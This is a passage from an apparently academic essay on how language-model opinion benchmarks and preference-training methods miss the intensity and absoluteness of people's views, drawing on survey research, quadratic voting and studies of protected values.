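Pew Research Center regularly asks a question about abortion with four answer options. In its *American Trends Panel Wave 185 Politics January Survey* (2026), 11% said abortion should be illegal in all cases, 28% said illegal in most, 37% said legal in most and 23% said legal in all. To make the arithmetic easier, suppose a population answers 10%, 30%, 35% and 25%, in the same order, and a model answers 0%, 40%, 35% and 25%. In both, 40% of answers say abortion should be illegal in all or most cases, but none of the model's answers say it should be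 illegal in all cases.

OpinionQA's formula gives this model a score of 0.967. A tenth of the probability has to move by one step, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.10. The formula divides that by 3, the largest possible distance with four options, and subtracts the result, 0.033, from 1. GlobalOpinionQA's formula gives the same model about 0.765.

The losses of 0.033 and 0.235 can't be compared directly because the two formulas use different scales. It is fairer to compare the loss from the missing group with the losses from other errors under the same formula.

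| Model's answers, from "illegal in all cases" to "legal in all cases" | What is wrong | OpinionQA formula | GlobalOpinionQA formula | Total variation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 40%, 35%, 25% | No absolute opponents | 0.967 | 0.765 | 0.10 |
| 20%, 20%, 35%, 25% | Twice as many absolute opponents | 0.967 | 0.860 | 0.10 |
| 10%, 30%, 25%, 35% | Too many answers of "legal in all cases" | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.10 |
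| 25% each | Blind guess | 0.917 | 0.822 | 0.15 |

OpinionQA's formula gives the first three models the same score, higher than that of a blind guess. Leaving out every absolute opponent lowers the score exactly as much as doubling their number, or as moving 10% of the answers from "legal in most cases" to "legal in all cases". GlobalOpinionQA's formula ranks leaving them out as the worst of the four, below even the blind guess. That formula ignores the order of the options, but in this example it is more sensitive to the loss of one.

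The Jensen–Shannon distance depends on the ratio between the model's share and the public's share for each answer, so it rises steeply when a model never gives an answer that some people do give, whether or not that answer is absolute. If 30% instead said "illegal in all cases" and 10% said "illegal in most", and the model moved the 10% into the "all cases" group, the score would again be 0.765. This time, though, the model would have made every opponent absolute. OpinionQA's formula also gives both errors the same score.

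In OpinionQA's formula, the penalty also depends on the length of the scale. On a ten-point scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable", a model that put 10% of the population at 2 instead of 1 would lose only 0.011 from its score. This scale has the clearest absolute option, yet the formula deducts the least for missing it.

A model can lose a small group like this through an ordinary technical choice. Wu and colleagues read their models' option probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which greatly exaggerates the lead of the most likely option, and with a cut-off (top-p 0.9) that normally keeps only the most likely options that together reach 90%. If a model's ordinary probabilities exactly matched the invented population, that temperature would reduce the chance of "illegal in all cases" from 10% to about three in a million. The cut-off would then remove both absolute options,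 leaving only the two "most cases" answers. Their own method averages over many invented perspectives, so an absolute answer can come back if it is the most likely answer from one of them, but a method that asks only once per country can't recover it this way.

Wu and Bodhwani want evidence of "support preservation" as well as close frequencies before they accept a claim of distributional pluralism. The support of a distribution is the set of answers with nonzero probability. The first model in the table would fail this check, but the second would pass despite having twice as many absolute opponents as it should. The check also could not distinguish X from Y as long as the question is a plain yes or no.

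### Where the information disappears

Between a respondent's state of mind and a model's final score, information about intensity can disappear at five stages.

1. The wording of the question. If a survey asks only whether the law should allow something, nobody records what respondents would accept in return, and no later calculation can recover it. Preparing the questions for a model can remove more. OpinionQA leaves out questions that quote the respondent's previous answer, and a follow-up about how firmly someone holds that answer is often worded in that way.

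2. The merging of answer options. Pollsters often add "all cases" and "most cases" together. Among the older telephone polls that Pew Research Center lists for comparison, one by ABC News and the *Washington Post* in December 2005 and one by Pew in June 2017 have identical combined results: 57% for legal abortion and 40% against. In 2005, 30% of respondents chose one of the two "all cases" options. In 2017, 41% did. Averages merge even more. *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024) compared GPT-4's estimates with each country's mean on 18 "justifiable" questions. A country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10 has a mean of 5.5, and so does a country where everyone answers 5 or 6 in equal numbers.

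3. The summing over respondents. This is the step from p(a, s) to p(a). Santurkar and colleagues began with individual answers, so for OpinionQA a researcher can go back to Pew's data and see how the same person answered two questions in one poll. For GlobalOpinionQA that is impossible with the published file. According to the *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), it lists only the percentage of each country's respondents who chose each option.

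4. The distance. Even when an absolute option survives the first three stages, all three formulas treat it like any other option.

5. The averaging over questions. The missing absolute opponents cost the model 0.033 on one question by OpinionQA's formula. Averaged over 100 questions, that is about 0.0003, and over all 1,498 questions in OpinionQA it is about 0.00002. The larger loss by GlobalOpinionQA's formula shrinks as well. Wu and colleagues average over 28,763 combinations of country and question, so a loss of 0.235 on one of them changes the final figure by less than 0.00001. A model could leave out the absolute opponents of abortion in every one of the 131 countries in that set and lose only about 0.001.

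## Measuring how strongly people hold a view

A match score can account for intensity only if researchers have measured intensity in people. They can ask respondents to rate how strongly they hold their views, record what respondents have done about them, or give respondents a limited number of votes or amount of money and see how they divide it. These methods often give different results about who holds a view most strongly, and sometimes about which side does, so a score would depend on the method used.

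### Rating importance, certainty and moral conviction

The easiest method is to add a question or two to the survey. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) describes the usual questions, which ask how strongly people support a position and how important the issue is to them. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) lists the questions psychologists use to measure moral conviction.

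| What the rating measures | What respondents read | Usual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of support | Do you favor that a great deal, moderately, or a little? | Three levels on each side |
| Importance | How important is this issue to you personally? | Five, from "not at all important" to "extremely important" |
| Certainty | How certain are you of your view? | A scale from "extremely uncertain" to "extremely certain" |
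| Moral conviction | How much are your feelings about this issue connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions? | Five, from "not at all" to "very much" |

Social psychologists class the first rating as a measure of extremity, because it records how much a person likes or dislikes the policy. The word "personally" matters in the second rating because someone may consider trade policy vital for the country but never think about it.

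Psychologists argued for a long time about whether such ratings all measure one underlying thing, in which case researchers could use any one of them. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) reviewed the dispute and concluded that the strength of an attitude has many separate facets. The ratings overlap, since people tend to be surer of views that matter to them. But they don't reliably reduce to a single factor, and each helps predict how people behave after researchers have allowed for the others.

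The ratings differ in how well they predict whether people will give steady answers over time. When researchers ask the same people the same question days or weeks apart, those who see a moral basis for their view tend to give steadier answers, on subjects from alcohol to same-sex marriage. The effect is modest and varies by topic, but it mostly holds up when researchers compare people who are equally certain. Certainty usually goes with steadier answers too. Importance often doesn't, and on some sets of topics, people who called an issue important gave less steady answers once the analysis allowed for the other ratings. But importance does help to predict who will act on an opinion. Researchers should therefore use different questions to predict whether a country's views will last and whether people will act on them.

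Moral conviction predicts several things that the other ratings don't. Skitka and colleagues contrast it with taste and convention. People who dislike coffee don't mind if others drink it. Americans think it wrong to drive on the left at home but don't object when the British do it. People who hold a view with moral conviction, however, tend to think it is objectively true and applies everywhere. Pooling three studies of 21 issues, Skitka and colleagues found that moral conviction had a correlation of 0.50 with seeing one's view as objectively true and 0.44 with seeing it as universal. Both correlations remained after they controlled for other measures of attitude strength.

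People with stronger moral conviction about an issue also tend to be more politically active, less tolerant of people who disagree, and more resistant to settling the matter by an agreed procedure. When the US Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that states could permit physician-assisted suicide, people's reactions depended on how much they saw the issue as a moral one, not on what they had thought of the court beforehand. In the kidney example, then, two countries could have the same share of opponents with the same importance ratings, yet opponents in one country might accept a referendum result that those in the other would keep fighting.

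Ratings of importance are a poor substitute for asking people whether they see an issue as moral. Skitka and colleagues point out that ratings such as importance and certainty are sometimes related to an outcome in the opposite direction from moral conviction. They also object to researchers deciding in advance which topics are moral. One analysis of the 2004 presidential election treated abortion and gay marriage as moral issues and the Iraq war and the economy as nonmoral ones, without asking voters whether they agreed. Some people support legal abortion simply because they want the option, and others oppose it because their church does. A benchmark designer therefore can't label the abortion questions "moral" and assume that everyone who answered them holds an intense view.

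These ratings all take seconds to collect, but they depend on people reporting their own attitudes accurately. Respondents have no reason to hold back, because they can rate every issue in the survey "extremely important". Two people who choose that answer may also mean different things by it.

### Feelings and actions on gun permits

Gun control in the United States shows how much people's self-ratings can differ from their behaviour. Most Americans have long told pollsters that people should need a police permit to buy a gun, but Congress has not passed such a law. A popular explanation is that the minority who oppose this care more about the issue.

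Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Attitude-action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control*, tested that explanation with a national survey. Supporters of gun permits reported slightly stronger feelings about the issue than opponents did, but opponents were much more likely to say they had written a letter or given money because of it.

Contexts' *The Gun Control Paradox*, an article in a sociology magazine, reports a similar survey from 2011. This time 57% favoured a permit law and 43% thought it would interfere too much with the right to own guns. The researchers then measured strength of opinion in three ways:

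- They asked how strong people's feelings about permits were compared with their feelings on other public issues. Supporters of permits claimed the stronger feelings.
- They asked how much a candidate's position on permits mattered when people decided how to vote for Congress. It mattered more to opponents.
- They asked whether people had ever written to an official about permits or given money to an organisation concerned with them. Among opponents, 13% had done both, against 3% of supporters.

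In a group of 1,000 such respondents, 570 would support permits, and about 17 of them would have both written and given money. Of the 430 opponents, about 56 would have done both. A legislator who heard only from the most active people would hear from about three opponents for every supporter, even though most respondents support permits.

The pattern has lasted, and the political scientist John Sides notes that the gap in action was wider in 2011 than in 1978. Pew Research Center (2013) found that 23% of people who put gun rights first had given money to an organisation active on gun policy, compared with 5% of those who put gun control first. In 2017, Pew found a smaller gap on a different measure, with 22% of those who wanted looser gun laws having at some time contacted an official about them, compared with 15% of those who wanted stricter laws.

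A record of past action reflects both how strongly people feel and how easy others have made it for them to act, so a self-rating that doesn't match it isn't necessarily noise. Schuman and Presser found that strong feelings went with action among opponents of permits but hardly did so among supporters. They suggest that the difference may lie in organisation. A person who feels strongly is more likely to write to a senator if a group supplies the address and the argument, and the opponents had better groups. In the 2011 survey, 34% of the opponents who had both written and given money belonged to the National Rifle Association, compared with 4% of the other opponents. Part of that link probably arises because members may count their dues as giving money.

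Another drawback of measuring action is that most people have done nothing about most issues, so the measure can identify a committed few but can't rank everyone else. Asking people about past letters and donations would reveal very little about their opinions on driverless vehicles, one of the subjects in OpinionQA.

### A fixed budget of votes

Cavaillé and colleagues looked for a survey question that would predict action better than ratings do. They describe a person's policy preference as a number between −1 and 1. The sign shows whether the person prefers the policy or the status quo, and the size shows the intensity. The closer the number is to either end, the more likely the person is to act on the preference even when that takes time, effort or money. Intensity defined this way depends partly on the status quo. A parent who cares deeply about schools but is happy with the present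 ones may have only a mild preference about a school reform.

Ratings measure this number badly, they argue, when people repeat the party line. A loyal Democrat knows that Democrats support abortion rights, and can answer "a great deal" and "extremely important" in an ordinary survey without giving anything up. People who would give up a weekend for the cause therefore end up in the same category as people who are only repeating their party's position. Ratings also let people avoid choices they face in politics. A voter who wants both a balanced budget and legal abortion can rate both as extremely important, but may find no party that offers both.

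Their alternative is quadratic voting, a method that Posner and Weyl adapted for surveys. Respondents receive 100 credits and a list of ten policies, and buy votes for or against each one. The price rises with the square of the number of votes:

cost of *v* votes on one policy = *v*² credits

One vote on a policy takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. Ten would use up the whole budget. Respondents see how many credits they have left and can change their votes until they are satisfied.

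Suppose two Democrats, Nadia and Paul, both answer "a great deal" to ordinary survey questions about five policies. With a budget of votes, they might answer as follows, casting none on the remaining five policies.

| Policy | Ordinary answer from both | Nadia's votes (credits) | Paul's votes (credits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making guns harder to buy | Favour a great deal | 7 for (49) | 1 for (1) |
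| A nationwide abortion ban | Oppose a great deal | 5 against (25) | 3 against (9) |
| Paid leave for new parents | Favour a great deal | 4 for (16) | 4 for (16) |
| A $15 minimum wage | Favour a great deal | 3 for (9) | 7 for (49) |
| Regulating business to protect the environment | Favour a great deal | 1 for (1) | 5 for (25) |
| **Total** | | **100 credits** | **100 credits** |

Paul has been repeating the party line on guns, and the budget shows this because every extra vote on guns would leave him fewer votes for wages. Nadia can't add many more votes on guns either. An eighth vote would take another 15 credits, nearly as many as she spent on paid leave.

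The rising price gives people a reason to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose each vote on policy *k* is worth *u*ₖ to a respondent, who wants the greatest total value from 100 credits. Ignoring the need for whole numbers, the best choice is

*v*ₖ = 10 *u*ₖ / √(Σ *u*²)

where Σ adds up over all ten policies. Someone who cares twice as much about guns as about wages buys twice as many votes on guns. If every vote cost one credit however many the person had already bought, the same respondent would do best to put all 100 on a single favourite.

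The formula also exposes a weakness in the method, because a person's votes stay the same if all their *u* values double. A passionate activist and a mildly interested neighbour with the same relative priorities would fill in the survey identically. Respondents may leave credits unspent, but they gain nothing by doing so. The budget therefore measures how much a person cares about one issue relative to the others on the list, and Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that two people who each buy three votes may not care equally.

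#### The experiment

In October 2018, Cavaillé and colleagues surveyed 3,551 US citizens about the ten policies, using a panel designed to represent the adult population. They randomly assigned each respondent to one of three methods. The first group rated how much they favoured or opposed each policy on a scale from −3 to +3. The second group answered the same questions and also rated each issue's personal importance from 1 to 5. The researchers multiplied the two answers to get a scale from −15 to +15. The third group received the budget of votes.

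All respondents then learned that 40 of them would win $100 in a lottery, and they decided how much of the prize they would give to an advocacy group if they won. They could choose one of four groups, on either side of gun control or immigration, and keep the rest. Respondents believed the donations were real when they made their decisions, but the researchers later discovered that rules on tax-exempt research funds forbade the donations, so the winners received the full $100.

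Four months later, 1,569 of the respondents took part again. They could write comments to the Senate about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage. The researchers measured effort by counting the characters. Respondents also divided lottery money between themselves and a political independent, and could raise or lower the gift after learning that this person had supported a pro-immigration group and an anti-gun-control group. Few respondents agreed with both choices, so most had to decide which issue mattered more to them.

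For each task, the researchers estimated how much behaviour changed between the lowest and highest answers on each scale, in standard deviations (a unit based on how widely behaviour varies from person to person). For donations on guns, the change was 0.59 standard deviations larger with the budget than with the plain ratings. On all four measures from the second round, the budget's estimates were at least twice those of the plain ratings. Multiplying by importance increased the estimates by at most half, and Cavaillé and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the results from those of the plain ratings on any of the study's six measures.

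Those figures favour the budget, but the second round was too small to establish that the budget does better than ratings combined with importance. Comparisons between the two ends of a scale also depend on which respondents are there. Most respondents gave gun control the strongest possible support in the plain ratings, whereas very few people spend half their credits on one issue, so the top of the voting scale holds a far more select group. That helps researchers find the most committed people, but the budget may improve the ranking of everyone else less. Cavaillé and colleagues also report that the noise in the answers grew along with the signal, perhaps because 100 credits are too few for some people and too many for others.

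In the study, nearly everyone said they strongly supported requiring employers to pay women and men equally for the same work, so the plain ratings hardly separated women from men. But in the group given a budget for buying votes, the share of women rose with the number of votes bought for equal pay. Parental leave showed the same pattern when comparing people who had recently had children, or planned to, with everyone else. A model that answered "strongly favour" on equal pay would match women and men about equally well, so its match score would miss that women were more willing to use their limited votes on the issue.

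The budget took respondents about as long as ratings combined with importance, apart from a 90-second video that explained the rules. But 6% of people dropped out, compared with 1% for the other methods, and total data loss was 10%, compared with 4%. Votes also depend on which other issues are on the list. If the researchers had added a wealth tax, Paul might have moved some of his minimum-wage votes to it without caring any less about wages. A researcher couldn't put all 1,498 OpinionQA questions on one list, and votes from separate lists would not be directly comparable. A budget also can't identify people who would refuse any trade-off on an issue, because seven votes against an abortion ban show only that the issue ranks high.

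### What a better answer is worth

Developers of language models have the same problem when they collect human feedback. They typically show a paid worker, or *labeller*, two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on many thousands of such choices. The three methods in the rest of this section are meant to capture how strong those preferences are as well. Their data cover preferences between chatbot responses and don't show how strongly anyone opposes abortion or paid kidney donation, but some of the reasoning still applies to opinion surveys.

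In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method can always find the best model if its only data are choices of the form "A is better than B". The proof needs just two models and two prompts.

1. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question. The second gives the better answer to a request for a birthday poem. They are identical on everything else.
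2. One developer thinks the medical question matters more and so prefers the first model. Another thinks the poem matters more and prefers the second.
3. The two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so their recorded choices are the same.
4. Any training method that receives the same data must return the same model. Whichever it returns, one of the developers gets the wrong one.

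The argument has the same form as the one about countries X and Y. The theorem rules out a method that is *always* right, but it does not establish how often a method based on simple choices will be wrong in practice.

Developers usually try to get round the problem by inferring strength from how often people choose one response over another. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a reward *r* and

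probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

If people choose A nearly every time, the model scores A as much better. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula gives the two preferences equal weight. Most feedback datasets also contain only one judgement on each pair, so they don't show how often people choose one response over the other.

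#### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum measured how strongly labellers preferred one response to another by asking for a price. Labellers ranked the better response first and entered the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. For some of the data, they instead compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1.

Five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, made more than 25,000 of these judgements. They reported that entering a price made each item take about 6% to 10% longer. The prices look sensible in Whitfill and Slocum's published examples. For a prompt about common data structures in computing, one response was a proper list, worth 6.34, and the other was only a spreadsheet error message. For two adequate explanations of "nuclear family", the better one was worth 0.13.

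To check that the prices contained real information, the researchers trained one model on the prices and another on the choices alone, then had both predict prices that were not in the training data. The model trained on prices had a 55.92% lower squared error. The comparison favours that model, however, because only it was trained to predict prices, and part of its advantage may come from having learned the typical size of the answers.

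Another experiment is more convincing. Labellers compared pairs of simple models that differed on only three prompts, and said which model they preferred overall. A method that used prices picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for a method that used choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the price-based method was right 92% of the time and the choice-based method 33%. The price-based method had a narrower advantage in full-scale training. On new pairs, it ranked the better response first 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for the standard method. It did better on pairs for which labellers had named high prices, but worse on matters of style.

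The prices were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that hypothetical and real prices don't differ greatly. Agreement among the labellers was also only about 67% on a small set of shared items.

A pollster using this method would also have to account for wealth, because people with more money can name higher prices for the same strength of feeling. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for differences between labellers by dividing each person's prices by the spread of that person's prices. This suits their purpose, because they treat the data as evidence of a single set of preferences, the developer's. In a population survey, it would erase the difference between someone who cares intensely about many issues and someone who cares mildly about the same ones, just as a fixed budget of votes does. Their theory also assumes that every improvement has a finite price, which excludes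 people who would refuse any sum.

### Inferring strength without asking

Most existing feedback data contain no prices, so other researchers try to recover strength from what is already there. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, use only the choices. They start from Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, a common training method that makes a model more likely to write the responses people chose. DPO treats the probability of choosing the better response as

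P = σ(*β* · Δ*r*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

Here Δ*r* is the gap in reward between the two responses, and *β* is how sharply people respond to that gap. Ordinary DPO uses the same *β* for every comparison. MixDPO lets *β* vary from one comparison to the next and averages the formula over a range of values. Training finds the range that best fits the choices.

The program infers that *β* varies if, as the reward gap grows, choices become one-sided more slowly than a single *β* would predict. For example, suppose half the judgements have a *β* of 0.5 and the other half a *β* of 3. When the gap is 1, people choose the better response 62% of the time in the first half and 95% in the second, or 79% overall. A single *β* of 1.31 would also give 79%, so choices at this gap can't distinguish the two cases. When the gap is 2, the mixture gives 86%, while the single *β* gives 93%.

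The range describes the dataset as a whole, not which people felt strongly or about what. A high *β* means that choices follow the reward gap closely, which could be because people care, read carefully, or find the prompt easy to judge. The program also has to learn the reward gaps from the same choices, so its estimate of *β* depends on the assumed shape of the formula.

Imai and colleagues tested the method on three sets of feedback. On PRISM, in which more than 1,500 people judged conversations that were partly about values and controversies, one version of MixDPO raised a small model's win rate against a baseline from 51.1% to 62.3%, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. On Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, the same version lowered the win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%, while a second version raised it to 71.7%. The estimated range of *β* narrowed quickly on Anthropic's data and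 stayed wider on PRISM, as Imai and colleagues expected, because PRISM has a greater variety of people and topics. Training took 2% to 10% longer than with ordinary DPO. These results show that a variable *β* can produce better responses, but they don't establish that *β* measures strength of preference, because the study didn't compare it with what people say or do about their preferences.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers how strongly people prefer a response from clues such as how quickly they chose it, since people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. Some people are slow at everything, so the method compares times only within a group, such as the judgements of a single annotator. If one annotator took 1.2 seconds over a first pair of responses, 1.7 over a second and 2.3 over a third, the program learns to make the gap between the two responses'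 rewards largest for the first pair and smallest for the third. It uses only the order of the times. Each ranking also has an added item at the bottom with a fixed gap of zero, which pushes the program to give the chosen response the higher reward.

Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a program has learned strength as well as direction. They calculate the correlation, across many pairs of responses, between the true and predicted sizes of the gap, ignoring which response is better. A result of 1 means the program has learned the relative sizes perfectly, and 0 means it has learned nothing about them. The check requires the true gaps, which researchers know only in simulations. In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank recovered the gaps better than the Bradley–Terry method did, and it predicted choices as well as that method with 61% to 83% of the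 data.

Results were weaker on real data. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses and four people judged each pair. Response times gave poor results, possibly because the workers also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings, which added noise to the timing. The workers' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" improved the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair did help, raising the benchmark score by 3.0 points.

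Agreement would not measure how strongly the public holds a view, because it is just the distribution of opinion. A method that infers strength from agreement would assign the same intensity to countries X and Y, although five times as many people in Y would never accept payment for kidneys. Agreement may well be a good guide to which of two chatbot responses is better, and by how much.

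## Measuring whether people would give up a view for any benefit

Suppose the council in the lime-tree example asks residents what sum would make up for losing the trees. Anna writes 50 euros and Dov writes 20,000. Eva leaves the line blank, because naming any sum would mean agreeing to lose the trees for it. The average won't show her refusal whether the council leaves out her form or counts it as zero. Leaving it out gives 10,025 euros, which reflects only the residents who would accept money. Counting it as zero gives 6,683 euros, as though she didn't mind losing the trees.

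Some people refuse to name a price when real surveys ask for one. In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) describe respondents who say that all the money in the world would not be enough, or who fill the margins with complaints about the researchers' insensitivity. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock argue that people asked to put a money value on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question morally offensive, not merely confusing. Economists call such answers "protest responses". According to Baron and Leshner, economists usually treat them as a flaw in the survey's design and try to fix it by asking whether the person would accept a particular sum, yes or no. This produces an answer, but a "no" to 10,000 euros could come from someone whose price is 20,000 or from someone who would refuse any sum.

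Even people who name a sum may not mean it as a price. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave 248 people, mostly students, a set of proposals, such as logging old trees in a national park to harvest organisms that might lead to a drug for multiple sclerosis. Those who disliked a proposal or were undecided stated the smallest yearly saving in tax and insurance that would make them approve. The researchers concluded that these amounts are better understood as measures of attitude, like ratings, than as economic values.

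A fixed budget of votes avoids the offence but still doesn't show whether a respondent would give up a view for any benefit. If one policy has infinite value for a respondent, the quadratic voting formula puts all ten votes on it. Dov could also put all ten votes on one policy, just because nothing else on the list matters to him. If two policies have infinite value, the formula has no solution.

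### Why no number is high enough

The difference between Dov and Eva can be stated exactly with three outcomes.

- A: the trees stay and the town gets a clinic.
- B: the trees stay and there is no clinic.
- C: the council fells the trees.

Both of them prefer A to B and B to C. Now offer them a gamble that gives A, except for a probability *p* that something goes wrong and gives C. *Continuity* is the assumption that for some *p* the gamble is exactly as good as B. For Dov, that might be a risk of 1 in 1,000. If A is worth 1 to him and B is worth 0, then

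0 = (1 − *p*) · 1 + *p* · *u*(C), so *u*(C) = −(1 − *p*) / *p*

and losing the trees is worth −999. Someone even more attached to them, who breaks even at 1 in a million, gets −999,999.

Eva would take a certain A over B, but she rejects the gamble at every *p* above zero. No risk makes the gamble and B equally good to her, so no value of *u*(C) describes her. Any finite value, however large, implies that she would accept a small enough risk. An absolute commitment is therefore different from the highest point on a scale of intensity.

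This also doesn't mean that Eva is confused. She could rank every plan by the chance that the trees survive and consider the clinic only when two plans tie on that, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words that share the first. Such a ranking covers every case and is consistent, and it violates only continuity.

Whitfill and Slocum's guarantee that training on prices finds the best model, given enough data, depends on people's preferences being continuous. Their theorem also assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and independent, and that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change their order. In their scheme, the values of improvements add up, so if a labeller pays 100 to remove a dangerous medical answer, 101 slightly better birthday poems worth 1 each outweigh its removal.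 A developer who would not accept the dangerous answer for any number of better poems falls outside the theorem. Labellers also set their prices within a fixed total budget, which limits how strong a preference anyone can express.

### Questions that allow a refusal

Psychologists dealt with this by making refusal one of the answers. The usual question goes back to *Protected Values*. Bartels and Medin's *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* includes a version with three options: the respondent doesn't object to the action, finds it acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or finds it unacceptable whatever the benefits. Lim and Baron asked students in three countries a similar question. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) used one version with Americans and another with Palestinians.

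| Source | What respondents considered | Answer that counts as a refusal to trade |
|---|---|---|
| Bartels and Medin, after *Protected Values* | Causing the extinction of fish species | "This is not acceptable no matter how great the benefits" |
| Lim and Baron | 20 actions, including letting people sell their organs | "This should not be allowed under any circumstances" |
| Sheikh and colleagues, US adults | Which of two opposing statements they hold, and whether they would switch for money | No sum would be enough |
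| Sheikh and colleagues, Palestinian adolescents | Giving up the right of return, if that led to a state where Palestinians lived in peace | Palestinians "should not even think about" it, however great the benefits |

The wordings are not interchangeable, because the American version mentions only money and so probably counts too many people as unwilling to give up a view for any benefit. The 334 adults who took it refused to switch on an average of 22 out of 31 statements, which ranged from belief in God to "I am a Mac". Some of them may feel that nobody should take money for changing their mind about anything. Others may be unable to stop believing something on request. Eva's neighbours could all refuse money for the trees and still accept a clinic. But the refusals are informative, because in the earlier work from which Sheikh and colleagues took the measure, refusing strongly predicted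 whether people would auction off their position for real money.

The Palestinian version is more demanding because it names a benefit that most respondents would value highly. The respondents were adolescents from a long-running study of 600 young people in the West Bank and Gaza. Even with that benefit, 84.1% said Palestinians should not even consider giving up the right of return, 89.7% said the same about giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem, and 86.8% said the same about recognising the right of the Jewish people to Israel.

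Sheikh and colleagues also cite studies of such conflicts in which people became more opposed to a compromise over a sacred value when researchers added money or other material benefits. Someone who would accept the compromise at some price should become less opposed. A survey that raises a cash offer step by step may therefore cause some of the refusals it records.

Lim and Baron's study is close to a real case of countries X and Y. They surveyed 58 students in Malaysia, 90 in Singapore and 66 in the United States.

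| Action | Answer | Malaysia | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing with explosives that damage coral reefs | Opposed at all | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| | Opposed under any circumstances | 78% | 71% | 51% |
| Abortion early in pregnancy | Opposed at all | 80% | 74% | 53% |
| | Opposed under any circumstances | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Almost the same share of each group opposed reef fishing, but a much larger share of the Malaysians than of the Americans would allow no exception. A larger share of the Singaporeans than of the Americans opposed abortion, but a smaller share would allow no exception. On organ sales, the share who would allow no exception was 30% in Malaysia, 58% in Singapore and 41% in the United States. The samples are small and consist of students, so the results are weak evidence about the three countries, but they do show that the gap between opposition and absolute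 opposition can vary a good deal between real groups.

Across all 20 actions, 54.5% of the answers were absolute. Lim and Baron chose actions they expected to provoke protected values, so this figure is not an estimate of how common those values are.

### Signs of a protected value

A single ticked box is weak evidence, so researchers have looked for other signs that go with it. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca proposed that people who refuse to trade are following a rule about actions, such as "do not destroy forests", rather than weighing up results. If so, they should care less about the amount of damage, since one breach already breaks the rule, and more about whether they take part, even when their participation changes nothing. They should also see the rule as an obligation for everyone, feel anger at the thought of a trade, and tell themselves that no trade is needed.

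One of their questions about participation is about buying shares in a company that does the forbidden thing. The respondent can buy the last share in a special offer. If they don't, somebody else will, and the purchase won't affect the price. Buying it makes no difference to any forest, so a person who cares only about results has no reason to refuse.

In Baron and Spranca's studies, all five predicted signs were associated with refusal to trade. This held even when respondents knew that the experimenters couldn't tell which values their answers concerned, so a wish to look principled can't fully explain it. Lim and Baron then checked whether the signs simply reflect stronger opposition.

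| Statement about the action | Not opposed | Opposed, but would trade | Opposed under any circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is worse if twice as many people do it | 43% | 50% | 36% |
| Nobody should invest in a company or state that takes part | 34% | 51% | 84% |
| People have an obligation to try to stop it | 36% | 58% | 83% |
| People who say it is needed are looking after themselves | 60% | 60% | 85% |
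| Thinking about it makes me angry (1 to 7) | 3.29 | 3.25 | 4.29 |

The first row is the most useful. Agreement rises from people who don't mind the action to people who oppose it, as expected if stronger opposition means more concern about the amount, but falls among those who refuse any trade. If absolute opponents were just stronger opponents, agreement should have kept rising. The anger row is less striking, and it measures anger about the issue in general rather than about a proposed trade. Absolute opponents rated the strength of their feelings at an average of only 4.71 out of 7, so quite a few of them must resemble Eva, who refuses without feeling very strongly.

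Insensitivity to quantity is a poor test for individuals, however, because its relationship to protected values can depend on how the question is asked. Bartels and Medin gave 74 students problems such as one in which a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it each year would save them but wipe out some species downstream. Half the students named the largest loss downstream that they would accept. Those with more protected values accepted smaller losses, and the correlation between protected values and sensitivity to quantity was −0.57. The other half answered yes or no to losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species. Among them the correlation was +0.38, so those with more protected values tended to be more sensitive to quantity. Bartels and Medin suggest that people given a list of rising numbers focus on the net benefit, while people asked an open question focus on whether to act at all.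 They compare this to the owner of an heirloom, who may be reluctant to sell at any price but, after deciding to sell, may insist on the best price possible out of respect for the object.

### Taboo and tragic choices

Psychologists distinguish a *taboo trade-off*, between a sacred value and an ordinary one such as money, from a *tragic trade-off*, between two sacred values. In a *routine trade-off*, neither value is sacred.

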